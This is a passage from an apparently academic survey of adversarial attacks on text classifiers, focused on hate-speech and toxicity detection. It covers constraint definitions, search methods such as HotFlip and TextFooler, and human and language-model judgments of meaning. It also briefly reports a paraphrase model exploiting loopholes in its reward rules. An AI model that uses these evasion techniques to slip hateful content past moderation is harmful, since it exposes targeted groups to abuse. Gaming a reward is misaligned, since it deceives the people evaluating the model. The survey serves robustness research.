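p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′

where p(y | x′) is the probability of label y for the altered input under the true data distribution. The original label must remain the likeliest, but it need not be certain. This suits hate speech, where the shares of annotators choosing each label can serve as rough estimates. If two annotators call an altered post hateful and one calls it offensive, it has kept its label. If three annotators choose three different labels, none is ahead and the post cannot count as an adversarial example for any of them.

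Chai and colleagues set a narrower condition with their "identical meaning set", which contains all texts that convey one underlying meaning h. With m(x′) for the meaning of x′, it is

M(h) = {x′ : m(x′) = h}

and an attacker who starts from x must stay within M(m(x)). A threat to kill and a euphemism for the same threat belong to one such set. Threats against two different groups do not, although both are hateful. Chai and colleagues derive the condition from what attackers want. A person who replaced a threat with a remark about playing basketball would get past the classifier, but the threat would be gone.

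Meaning is at least as hard to determine as the label. Even the milder insult in their own example arguably means something different. Many researchers have not even checked whether their changes preserve the label. In their 2019 survey of attacks on language models, Zhang and colleagues insisted that a change must not alter the correct output, and found that few of the studies they reviewed had considered this.

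Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure of distance cannot, in general, replace such judgments. They call a distance "aligned" with people's labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with a different label. With an aligned distance for posts, anyone could classify every post correctly from one example of each label, by copying the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

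If the distance isn't tied to the data distribution, every limit ε allows too many or too few changes to some inputs. For example, a limit of one changed word allows inserting "not", which can reverse a post's meaning, but excludes misspelling two slurs. A limit of two allows the misspellings, but also many more ways to reverse the meaning.

Another solution is to keep the allowed set and correct the label in the formula, so that the attacker maximises ℓ(f(x′), O(x′)) instead of ℓ(f(x′), y). The loss for "love" then falls from 4.02 to 0.02. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) compares the two formulas and notes that the best possible classifier can reach zero risk under the corrected one, but may not under the usual one. Pydi and Jog (2022) explain in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, when the label is fixed and changes of up to ε are allowed, zero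 risk requires the two kinds of input to be at least 2ε apart. If a hateful and a harmless text are closer than that, some input between them may belong to both allowed sets, and the classifier must then be wrong for one of them.

The correction is attractive but laborious, because someone has to supply O(x′) for every text the search visits. Random letters also still have no label. Researchers therefore usually keep y and try to restrict the allowed set to texts for which y remains correct.

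### Keeping the text plausible

A condition on meaning does not rule out texts that nobody would write. A post can repeat itself four hundred times or spell every word backwards and, to a patient reader, still mean the same. The plausibility constraint addresses this with the data distribution:

A(x) = {x′ : m(x′) = m(x) and p_D(x′) ≥ τ}

Here p_D(x′) is the probability of the text x′ under D, and τ is the lowest probability allowed.

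A fixed τ treats long posts unfairly. If each word has a probability of about 1/100 given the words before it, a post of five words has a probability of 10^−10 and a post of twenty words has one of 10^−40. A limit low enough to admit ordinary long posts also admits a great deal of short nonsense. Comparing the altered text with the original avoids much of this problem:

p_D(x′) / p_D(x) ≥ κ

Suppose that writers on a forum misspell the abusive word once for every fifty times they spell it normally. The ratio for the misspelt post is then about 0.02, so the post is in the allowed set if κ is 0.01 but not if κ is 0.05. Nothing about the classifier determines which value is right. Developers also have to estimate the probabilities in this ratio, usually with a language model.

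Stutz and colleagues express plausibility geometrically, for images. Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and they assume that the real images lie on a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all arrangements. If π(x′) is the point on the manifold nearest to x′, the constraint becomes

A(x) = {x′ : O(x′) = O(x) and ‖x′ − π(x′)‖ ≤ η}

with η = 0 for images exactly on the manifold. To test this, they generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating them, so that they knew the manifold exactly. The usual adversarial examples turned out to lie about as far from the manifold as from the original image. The attack had moved almost straight off the surface.

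They then searched on the manifold itself. An encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder, dec, turns such lists back into images. The attacker changes z instead of the pixels:

max over ζ with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of ℓ(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

where ζ is the change and η now limits how much each number in z may move. A separate encoder and decoder for each label help to keep the label fixed. Attacks of this sort were significantly harder to find, but they existed, and they looked like real variations, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail.

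More training data reduced both the success of on-manifold attacks and the ordinary test error, but barely affected the success of the usual attacks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning good performance on new examples from the same distribution. The link was weaker on photographs of clothing, where they had to approximate the manifold with a trained decoder. Texts do not form a smooth surface, so the geometry does not apply to them exactly.

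The conclusion still matters for text because it shows a drawback of strict plausibility. If the allowed set contains only texts that are likely under D, a large enough ordinary test would also find its adversarial examples. Searching the set finds them sooner, which is useful, but the set excludes new ways to disguise hate speech, which are the main reason to worry about attackers.

### Worst texts and worst distributions

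The robust risk averages the loss on the worst allowed text for each post. It also equals the ordinary expected loss under a different distribution. Seeing it this way makes clearer what we assume about the world when we choose an allowed set.

Think of D as amounts of probability resting on texts. To turn D into another distribution D′, someone carries probability from some texts to others. The ∞-Wasserstein distance, W∞(D, D′), is the smallest r for which this is possible without carrying any of it further than r. Pydi and Jog prove that

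E over x from D of [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ] = max over D′ with W∞(D, D′) ≤ ε of E over x′ from D′ of ℓ(f(x′), y)

where d is the distance between two inputs. Each text carries its label with it when it moves, so the shares of hateful and harmless posts stay the same.

The proof has two steps. Under any permitted D′, each unit of probability has moved from some x to an x′ within ε of it, so its loss is at most the worst loss within ε of x, and the right side cannot exceed the left. Conversely, moving every x to its worst neighbour within ε gives a permitted D′, because no text moves further than ε, and the expected loss under this D′ equals the left side. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) uses this construction in its proof. Pydi and Jog devote much of their paper to the extra technical conditions that continuous inputs require, but finite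 sets of texts do not need them.

Suppose the hateful posts on a site come in two forms. The original post from the table makes up 60% of them and has a loss of 0.08, but a misspelling one edit away has a loss of 1.31. A second post makes up the other 40% and has a loss of 0.30, and no single edit raises it. The expected loss over hateful posts is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.17. If attackers may make one edit, the robust expected loss is 0.6 × 1.31 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.91. This equals the expected loss on a site where every writer of the first post has switched to the misspelling.

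The same argument works for any allowed sets A(x), even those not defined by a distance, if we replace "within ε of x" with "in A(x)". Choosing A(x) therefore amounts to choosing which other distributions the classifier should be able to handle.

W∞ limits how far each text may move but not how many texts move, so the worst case assumes that everyone who can gain from a disguise uses it. If only a tenth of the writers in the example did, the expected loss would be 0.24 instead of 0.91. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) gives a bound for shifts measured by the average movement. If D can become D′ with an average movement of at most μ, then for any radius R,

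error rate under D′ ≤ adversarial error rate within R + μ/R

The last term covers texts that move further than R, since their share can't exceed μ/R if the average distance is μ. If writers make 0.2 edits per post on average and the developer has tested all changes of up to two edits, the error rate on the new posts is at most 10 percentage points above the error rate found in that test. A platform can use this bound even if a few writers make changes well outside the allowed set.

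### Training data, live posts and future attacks

So far D has stood for "the texts people write", but a developer needs a source for it, and the easiest is the training data. A set tied to that data depends on how someone collected and cleaned it. If the cleaning removed odd characters and corrected spellings, the misspelt post has a probability close to zero, so the classifier in the table passes its test. Tramèr and colleagues note more generally that training and test data are often a sanitised part of what occurs naturally. People can easily label some inputs that have no chance of appearing in the dataset.

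Live posts better represent what the classifier will receive, but writers adapt to the classifier, so last month's posts partly reflect the filter that was running then. A misspelling may be rare only because the correct spelling still gets past the filter. Once a new classifier blocks the correct spelling, the misspelling can become common within days.

The texts that attackers will write next matter most for security, and they may have no fixed distribution. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain that this depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If an attacker's method ignores the classifier, it produces texts from a stable distribution, and a defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker studies the classifier and adapts to it, the distribution of attacks changes with each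 new version of the classifier.

Researchers' own ideas of realism vary too. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, define the feasible examples as

X_Ω = {x ∈ X : x satisfies every constraint in Ω}

where X is the set of all inputs and Ω is a list of constraints taken from the domain. For text, they count attacks that replace words with synonyms as realistic and an attack that edits letters, DeepWordBug, as unrealistic. That may be sensible for professionally edited prose. On a social network, misspelling a slur is easier than finding a synonym for it and requires no software.

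Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are easier to produce, protects a classifier against realistic ones. It did for botnet detection but gave almost no protection for malware. For text, it helped somewhat, but less than training on realistic examples. Generating more unrealistic examples did not close the gap. They found that unrealistic examples help if they shift the classifier's internal representation in a similar direction to realistic attacks, and about as far. So a developer who has misjudged D may still get some protection, but can't rely on it.

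### Attackers who leave the distribution

Attackers do not have to write plausible texts. Gilmer and colleagues raise this objection to most research on adversarial examples, which assumes that the attacker gets a random input and may change it only slightly. They describe attackers with much more freedom. Some may change an input in any way that preserves its content, even if the change is obvious. Others may write anything that carries a certain kind of content, and some face no restriction on the input at all. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system for which the attacker needed a change that nobody could notice.

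One of their examples, which comes close to hate speech, is a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable content onto a social network. The troll has no original post to preserve, so the set of all hateful texts, which seemed defective earlier because it made x irrelevant, describes the troll's options quite accurately.

An attacker can leave an input unchanged and hope that the classifier gets it wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". The tweet classifier described in the first section found 61% of the hateful tweets, so the other 39% would have passed unaltered. A troll with a supply of similar tweets would need between two and three attempts on average to get one through. Gilmer and colleagues warn that many defences against small changes increase the ordinary error rate, which makes this attack easier.

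Gilmer and colleagues also showed how little protection a narrow set can give. A digit classifier by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had withstood many attempts to fool it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by any amount. People could still read every digit, but the classifier's accuracy under attack was zero. In another test, they drew a random line across the image, without any knowledge of the classifier, and half the time fooled it within six tries.

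These results count against overly narrow sets, but they don't justify an unrestricted one. Gilmer and colleagues recommend deriving the set from what attackers do against real systems. They praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built to withstand misspelt words. Spammers were misspelling words at the time, so the filter addressed a real problem, although a determined attacker could still have got past it. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry likewise advises researchers to state what they want to be secure against and where they can accept being vulnerable.

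When an attacker wants to convey a particular hateful message, the condition might be that readers still receive the message and that an attacker could and would write the altered text. This excludes "love" and the random letters, however often they occur, because neither conveys that message. It includes the misspelling even on a site where nobody has used it yet, since anyone can think of it and type it. Under this condition, the classifier from the table fails on both sites. Observed posts are still evidence of what attackers are able and willing to do, but an alteration no longer has to be common to count.

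This does require a forecast of people's behaviour, and forecasts can be too pessimistic. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors of *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, adds a view of his own there: it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and equally unrealistic to assume that one always is. If a share a of inputs comes from attackers, the overall error rate is

(1 − a) × (error rate on ordinary inputs) + a × (error rate under attack)

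Suppose a defence raises the ordinary error rate from 10% to 12% and lowers the error rate under attack from 60% to 40%. It reduces the overall error rate only if attackers write more than about 9% of the posts. Goodfellow cites a comparison of image classifiers in which this threshold was 7.1% for one defence.

Harmless posts need a different set of allowed changes from hateful ones. Their writers are not trying to evade the classifier and seldom have a reason to trigger it, so the changes that matter are the typos and phrasings that ordinary users produce anyway. The distribution of live text is the right limit for these posts. If a developer gives harmless posts the same broad set as hateful ones, the two sets are more likely to overlap, and any label the classifier gives a text in both sets will be wrong for either the harmless post or the hateful one.

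## How allowed sets are written down for text, and whether they keep the meaning

An attack may try thousands of versions of one post, too many for people to judge whether each keeps its meaning, so researchers define the allowed set through conditions that a program can check. Morris and colleagues sort these conditions into four groups, semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion, and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the semantics constraint because it changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammaticality constraint. Scrambling the letters of several words breaks the overlap constraint, which limits how much the spelling may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the non-suspicion constraint, because Shakespeare never wrote "gonna" and a reader may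 suspect that someone has altered the line.

Attackers do not always need all four. For example, people who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it, and don't mind as long as they can read it. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label too, but not always. If the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

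### Counting edits

The usual measure of overlap is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It is easy to compute but does not measure changes in meaning. For example, a limit of three edits allows "love" to become "hate", which reverses the meaning, but does not allow "film" to become "movie", which keeps the meaning but takes five edits.

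Some limits are also very loose. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attack recipes on toxic comments and tweets and listed each one's rules. One recipe, DeepWordBug, misspells words and allows up to 29 edits, which is enough to rewrite a short comment completely. Other recipes require that fewer than 10% of the words change, but in most texts that is still enough to replace "good" with "bad".

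Misspellings rarely change the meaning as long as they don't produce another word. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, accepted a character change only if the result was not in the vocabulary. They asked crowd workers to sort 600 news texts by topic, half of which they had altered so that a classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the unaltered texts and 85.7% on the altered ones.

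### Comparing word vectors and sentence vectors

For semantics, most attacks compare vectors. A program learns a vector for each word from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two word vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. An attack replaces a word only if the cosine between the vectors of the old and new words is above some threshold. Morris and colleagues point out that, for vectors of length 1, this is the same as a limit on distance, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). A threshold of 0.5 allows any word within a distance of 1, while a threshold of 0.9 allows only words within about 0.45.

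The main difficulty is that words with opposite meanings can have similar vectors. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, trace this to how programs learn vectors, often by predicting words from their context. "Good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, so they get similar vectors. Many attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

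Similarity thresholds still separate valid from invalid replacements poorly. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) compared replacements that fit the original word's sense with several kinds that do not, such as antonyms and synonyms of another sense. Cosine similarity identified the valid ones better than chance, but not well enough to be useful.

A strict threshold also leaves few attacks. For a version of HotFlip that replaces whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required a cosine above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and excluded very common words such as "the". They found only 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One of these replaced "exudes" with "infuses", which is not a close synonym. A fixed table of word vectors also excludes most misspellings, because they have no entry in it.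 The edits that changed readers' answers very little in the news experiment would fail this test.

Sentence encoders do the same for whole texts. They turn each text into a single vector, and the attack compares the vectors of the original and changed texts. Herel and colleagues tested the popular Universal Sentence Encoder on the sentence "This movie is so good". Replacing "good" with "bad" gave a similarity of 0.90 and replacing it with "tasty" gave 0.89, so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad".

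Their own encoder averages the vectors of seven small classifiers, which they trained on labelled collections such as restaurant reviews and texts expressing different emotions. It scored "bad" at 0.63 and "tasty" at 0.95. This example favours the encoder, because classifiers trained on labelled reviews learn to separate good from bad. None of the seven was trained on hate speech labels, so the encoder might be worse at separating an abusive name for a group from a neutral one.

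### Grammar, fluency and suspicion

Grammar checkers are the simplest test of grammaticality. LanguageTool, a free checker, applies thousands of hand-written rules and looks for unusual sequences of words. Morris and colleagues ran it on the output of TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. In 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's, it detected more errors than in the original. Some were mistakes that people seldom make, such as "can't compares". Across 3,115 examples, errors of this kind occurred 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the altered texts.

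A grammar check can remove clumsy replacements, but a sentence that passes may still mean the opposite of the original. The check can also exclude misspellings and slang, which are common in real posts.

Language models offer a more flexible test of fluency. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of T words is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) × the sum over t of ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100 for a text of any length. This avoids the problem from the previous section, where a fixed minimum probability was unfair to long posts.

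However, because perplexity averages over the words in a post, a misspelling raises it less in a long post than in a short one. Suppose a misspelling lowers one word's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million and leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged. The perplexity rises from 100 to 631 in a five-word post, but only to 158 in a twenty-word post. A limit of 200 would exclude the misspelling from the short post and allow it in the long one.

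Perplexity cannot detect a change of meaning or an attack if the text stays fluent. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts until another model misclassified them, then tried to detect the rewrites with a perplexity limit that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary texts. This limit missed 95.6% of the rewrites that their main method, using GPT-4o, had made from hateful or offensive tweets.

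A change is non-suspicious if a reader would not notice it, which depends on the setting. Zhu and colleagues asked annotators whether a person could plausibly have written each altered comment, and told them to accept internet language that breaks school grammar rules. A program that judges whether English sentences are acceptable had an F1 score of 70.5% against the annotators' answers, which rose to 88.9% after further training on about 2,400 of the annotated texts. General acceptability was evidently a poor substitute for what people find natural in online comments.

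### Combining the conditions

Most attacks combine several of these conditions. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the longer lists, and also uses a language model to estimate whether one sentence contradicts another. The table compares its rules with those of other attacks. The first four rows describe the attacks as Zhu and colleagues ran them.

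| Attack | What it changes | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | words, with a thesaurus | no special limit |
| DeepWordBug | characters | fewer than 30 edits |
| TextFooler | words | word similarity above 0.5, sentence similarity above 0.84, same part of speech |
| A2T | words | sentence similarity above 0.9, same part of speech, fewer than 10% of words changed |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, word version | words | word similarity above 0.8, same part of speech, no very common words |
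| Roth and colleagues | whole sentences | probability of contradiction below 0.2, sentence similarity at least 0.8, probability of being acceptable at least 0.5, length within 30 characters of the original |

The same post therefore has a different allowed set under each attack. The thresholds aren't comparable across rows, because the attacks use different vectors and encoders.

Roth and colleagues trained a language model to write paraphrases that lower a classifier's confidence, and withheld the reward whenever a paraphrase broke a rule. The model exploited gaps in the rules by writing very short sentences or by softening a text with an added word such as "however" at the start or end, so the researchers added the limit on length and a ban on such additions. Some gaps remained. In one published success, the original text reports that sales fell to 49.8 million euros from 59.9 million,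 and the paraphrase changes the earlier figure to 59 million.

### The size of the set and the search through it

Suppose a text has 20 words and the rules allow 10 possible replacements for each. There is one version with no replacement, 20 × 10 = 200 with one, and 190 × 100 = 19,000 with two, because 20 words form 190 pairs and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations. That makes 19,201 versions with at most two replacements. If any number of words may change, each word has 11 options, including staying as it is, so there are 11^20, or about 6.7 × 10^20, versions. A classifier that scores a thousand texts a second would take 19 seconds to score the smaller set and about 21 billion years to score the larger one.

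A rule about the whole sentence would remove many of these versions, but a program has to generate each version before it can check the rule. Attacks therefore examine only a small part of the set. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a guide to a software library for such experiments, divides an attack into a goal, constraints, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that chooses among them. An attack can't find a text that the transformation never proposes, even if the text meets every constraint.

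Of the common search methods, greedy search needs the fewest queries. TextFooler first estimates how much each word matters to the classifier, for instance by removing it and measuring how much the score changes. It then replaces the words in order of importance, each with the candidate that moves the score furthest toward a different decision, until the classifier changes its decision. For the 20-word text, this takes at most 20 queries for the ranking and 200 for the candidates.

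A greedy search can miss replacements that work only together. Suppose the original loss is 0.30, one replacement alone lowers it to 0.25, another lowers it to 0.28, and both together raise it to 1.10. A search that accepts only replacements that raise the loss rejects each one and never tries the pair. This can happen with neural networks because the effect of one word depends on the words around it.

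With access to the classifier's internals, an attacker can use gradients to find promising changes. HotFlip represents each position in a text by a list with one entry for every possible character, all zero except for a 1 at the current character. The gradient gives every entry a slope, and the estimated rise in the loss from replacing character a with character b is

(slope of the loss at b) − (slope of the loss at a)

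If the slopes are 0.9 and −0.4, the estimate is 0.9 − (−0.4) = 1.3. One run of the classifier and one gradient calculation give such an estimate for every possible single-character replacement in the text. Testing each replacement separately would take 4,900 runs for a 100-character text and a 50-character alphabet. The estimates can be wrong because a slope describes a tiny change, and replacing a character is a large one.

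Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore combined the gradient with a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising partly altered texts at each step. Changing at most 10% of the characters, they fooled a news topic classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even counting only mistakes it made with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search, which uses the same gradients but keeps only the best text at each step, did less well.

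GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of altered texts, keeps those that come closest to changing the classifier's output, combines parts of them into new texts, and adds random replacements. It needs no gradients and can find combinations that a greedy search misses, but it takes many more queries.

Morris and colleagues compared the greedy and genetic searches under identical constraints, on film reviews of about 20 words. With TextFooler's loose constraints, the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews with an average of 77 queries, and the genetic search on 95.0% with 3,226. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's because of looser constraints, not a better search. TextFooler accepted words with a similarity of 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75.

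The comparison also shows that, for at least 3.9% of the reviews, the allowed set contained an adversarial example that the greedy search did not find. Nobody knows how many more both searches missed, and only a proof that covers the whole set could rule out further examples.

Genetic searches are still used. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares a new genetic search with two earlier attacks, using reviews and news texts. In one news text, the earlier attack A2T replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday", which the paper criticises for changing a fact. The new attack replaced "Congress" with "Senate" in the same text. The paper calls this subtle, but it changes which body the sentence is about.

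### What human readers made of the altered texts

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the constraints preserved meaning. They attacked classifiers of film and service reviews and took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset. For each example, ten crowd workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated the statement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers required an average of 4 ("agree") to count the meaning as preserved. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

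Morris and colleagues avoided asking people whether two texts were "similar", as many earlier researchers had, because people tend to call texts similar when they share most of their words, even if their meanings are opposite.

They then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgments. Workers rated pairs of words, which led to a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Using that minimum, the researchers generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, which workers also rated. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning. The researchers also rejected any text with new grammatical errors. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search method.

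The ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset, but the attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on long film reviews, from 93.2% to 5.3% on service reviews and from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews. On two collections of sentence pairs, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, it fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%. The word threshold had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other rules, success on service reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%.

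Much of the attacks' original success evidently depended on changes that did not clearly keep the meaning. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that keep both meaning and grammar. This conclusion is less secure because strict thresholds can also reject texts that people would accept.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks that replace words. The texts were again film and service reviews, none longer than 50 words. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, and never saw both versions of the same review. For each one, they decided whether it was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it.

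Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered ones. Because people disagree with the dataset's labels even on unaltered text, this drop of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the damage than the 28% of altered reviews that received another label. Participants suspected a computer in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues had obtained similar figures for TextFooler, 57.0% and 18.6%.

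Participants gave the original label to 87.5% of the reviews altered by an attack called IGA, but to only 55.4% of those altered by BAE and CLARE, little better than guessing between two labels. BAE and CLARE use a language model to propose words that fit the sentence, and "bad" fits almost anywhere that "good" does. When participants compared the altered reviews with the originals, they saw new grammatical errors in only 16.4% of CLARE's texts, the lowest share of any attack, and in 47.0% of IGA's. A test of grammar alone would therefore have ranked CLARE above IGA, even though IGA's reviews kept their original label far more often.

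LanguageTool's results did not match people's judgments of grammar either. It found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while participants reported new errors in 40.6%. Participants were less likely to suspect a computer when they noticed grammatical errors (44.6% of altered reviews) than when they noticed none (73.0%), perhaps because they took mistakes as a sign of a human writer. Unclear meaning made them much more suspicious.

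The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants gave a review its original label, but reviews with more changes seemed more suspicious to them. This counts against relying on a cap on changed words to preserve the label, although a cap can make alterations harder to notice.

Neither study used hate speech, but Herel and colleagues did. Their five annotators, who were native speakers or had certified near-native English, judged whether the changed texts kept their meaning. TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder fooled a hate speech classifier on 69.1% of tweets. From a sample of 100 successes, the researchers estimated that it both fooled the classifier and kept the meaning on 27.0% of tweets. With their own encoder, the figures were 65.6% and 45.9%. The 27.0% and 45.9% estimates may be too high, because Herel and colleagues asked whether the texts had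 a "similar meaning", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues advise against.

With the stricter rules of TFAdjusted and the Universal Sentence Encoder, the attack fooled the classifier on only 2.6% of the tweets, and did so while keeping the meaning on 2.4%. The looser rules had produced about eleven times as many of these valid examples, so the strict thresholds excluded most of the valid attacks along with the invalid ones. At least for these tweets, a low success rate under strict thresholds is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

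### Language models as judges of meaning

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly asked language models whether an altered text keeps its meaning. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, build the judge into the definition of the set. They study models that answer questions from a supplied document, and allow an attacker to reword a question x as long as the two versions entail each other:

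A(x) = {x′ : x entails x′ and x′ entails x}

Entailment must hold in both directions. "The old cat is asleep" entails "the cat is asleep", but the second sentence does not entail the first, so dropping "old" loses information.

Some attacks generate thousands of candidates, and asking a judge about each one would be too slow. Sharma and colleagues instead search a set that is faster to check, which contains every text whose sentence vector has a similarity of at least τ to the original's. The judge checks only the final text. This keeps false successes out of the results, but the search misses any good rewording that the encoder scores below τ.

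To check the judge, a version of Google's Gemini, the researchers had two people assess 150 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. The model's kappa was 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

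*Brittlebench* (2026) reports nearly the same figure for GPT-4o. The model and three people rated how well paraphrases kept the meaning, using a five-point scale. GPT-4o's rating matched the people's rounded average in 83% of cases, and weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.68. In a wider check of 2,400 altered test questions, however, the judge found only five that failed to keep the meaning. When almost every text keeps its meaning, a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still miss most of the failures.

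*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this more directly, using 529 pairs of reviews in which crowd workers had tried to change the opinion of either the food or the service. Other workers labelled both versions, and their labels showed that 89 of the edits had failed. Two language models judged whether each edit had changed the intended opinion and nothing else important. They rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the pairs they accepted were correct according to the human labels. But they also rejected half of the correct edits, partly for clumsy wording or changes in meaning that the labels did not cover.

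These judges were not fully consistent. When the researchers showed them accepted edits again in a different order, the judges accepted only 86% to 94%. They also accepted between 52% and 88% of small changes of fact, partly because the rules tolerated minor differences. A judge like this would probably have accepted "Thursday" for "Wednesday" in some cases.

Another approach is to have a language model label the altered text and check whether the label has changed. *LBA* (2026), which presents a low-query attack, used GPT-4o to check film reviews altered by five word-replacement attacks. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly. Depending on the attack, it rated 61% to 66% of the altered reviews as having kept their label and 28% to 38% as fluent. But GPT-4o is acting as a classifier here, and a text that fools one classifier may fool another. Some of the reviews it relabelled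 may also have kept their meaning.

Judges can also accept rewrites that change the meaning. Sultana and colleagues had a language model score the similarity between each rewrite and its original, and counted an attack as successful only if the score was high enough. They inspected the results and found that Llama-3-70B had given high scores to texts that were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. Rewrites of hateful and toxic texts that passed the check often seemed less aggressive than the originals. Some of the attacks counted as successful may therefore not be adversarial examples.

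Zhu and colleagues used language models to clean up a large collection of attacks on toxicity classifiers. Annotators judged 88.5% of the raw altered texts still toxic. The researchers removed duplicates and unnatural texts, then kept only those that two models both labeled toxic. One was Mistral 7B, a small general model that they prompted with five examples and that was 76% accurate. The other was a classifier they trained on human labels. Annotators judged 94.2% of the remaining texts toxic.

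The last step, which brought that improvement, also reduced the collection from 401,782 texts to 264,672. If the annotators' samples are representative, about 353,000 texts were toxic before this step and 249,000 after it, so roughly three quarters of the discarded texts were valid. This estimate is rough because each sample contained only 200 texts. A classifier that does well on the cleaned collection may still fail on the valid attacks that the filter removed.

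## What counts as an allowed change when the text is hateful

Most of the tests described so far used reviews and news articles. A review stays negative if "terrible" becomes "bad", but a post can stop being hateful if a slur becomes a milder word. Readers of a hateful post may also not mind a visibly disguised word. Rules that work for reviews can therefore admit harmless texts and exclude real attacks when the original is hateful.

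### Synonyms that remove the offence

A slur names a group and expresses contempt for it. A neutral word for the same group may count as a synonym, but it leaves out the contempt. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, warn that ordinary synonym attacks tend to replace offensive words with less offensive ones, and so lose the meaning.

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called ToxicTrap, which normally requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.84, replacement words with the same part of speech, and changes to no more than 10% of the words. The paper tests it on a classifier trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues. In two of the published successes, "child" replaced a slur for disabled people and "wolf" replaced a homophobic slur. A language model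 had proposed both words because they fit the sentence. The classifier correctly gave each altered tweet a probability of more than 90% of being benign, so neither is an adversarial example. Another version of the second tweet is an adversarial example, because it replaced the original slur with a different homophobic slur and the classifier still gave it a 90% probability of being benign.

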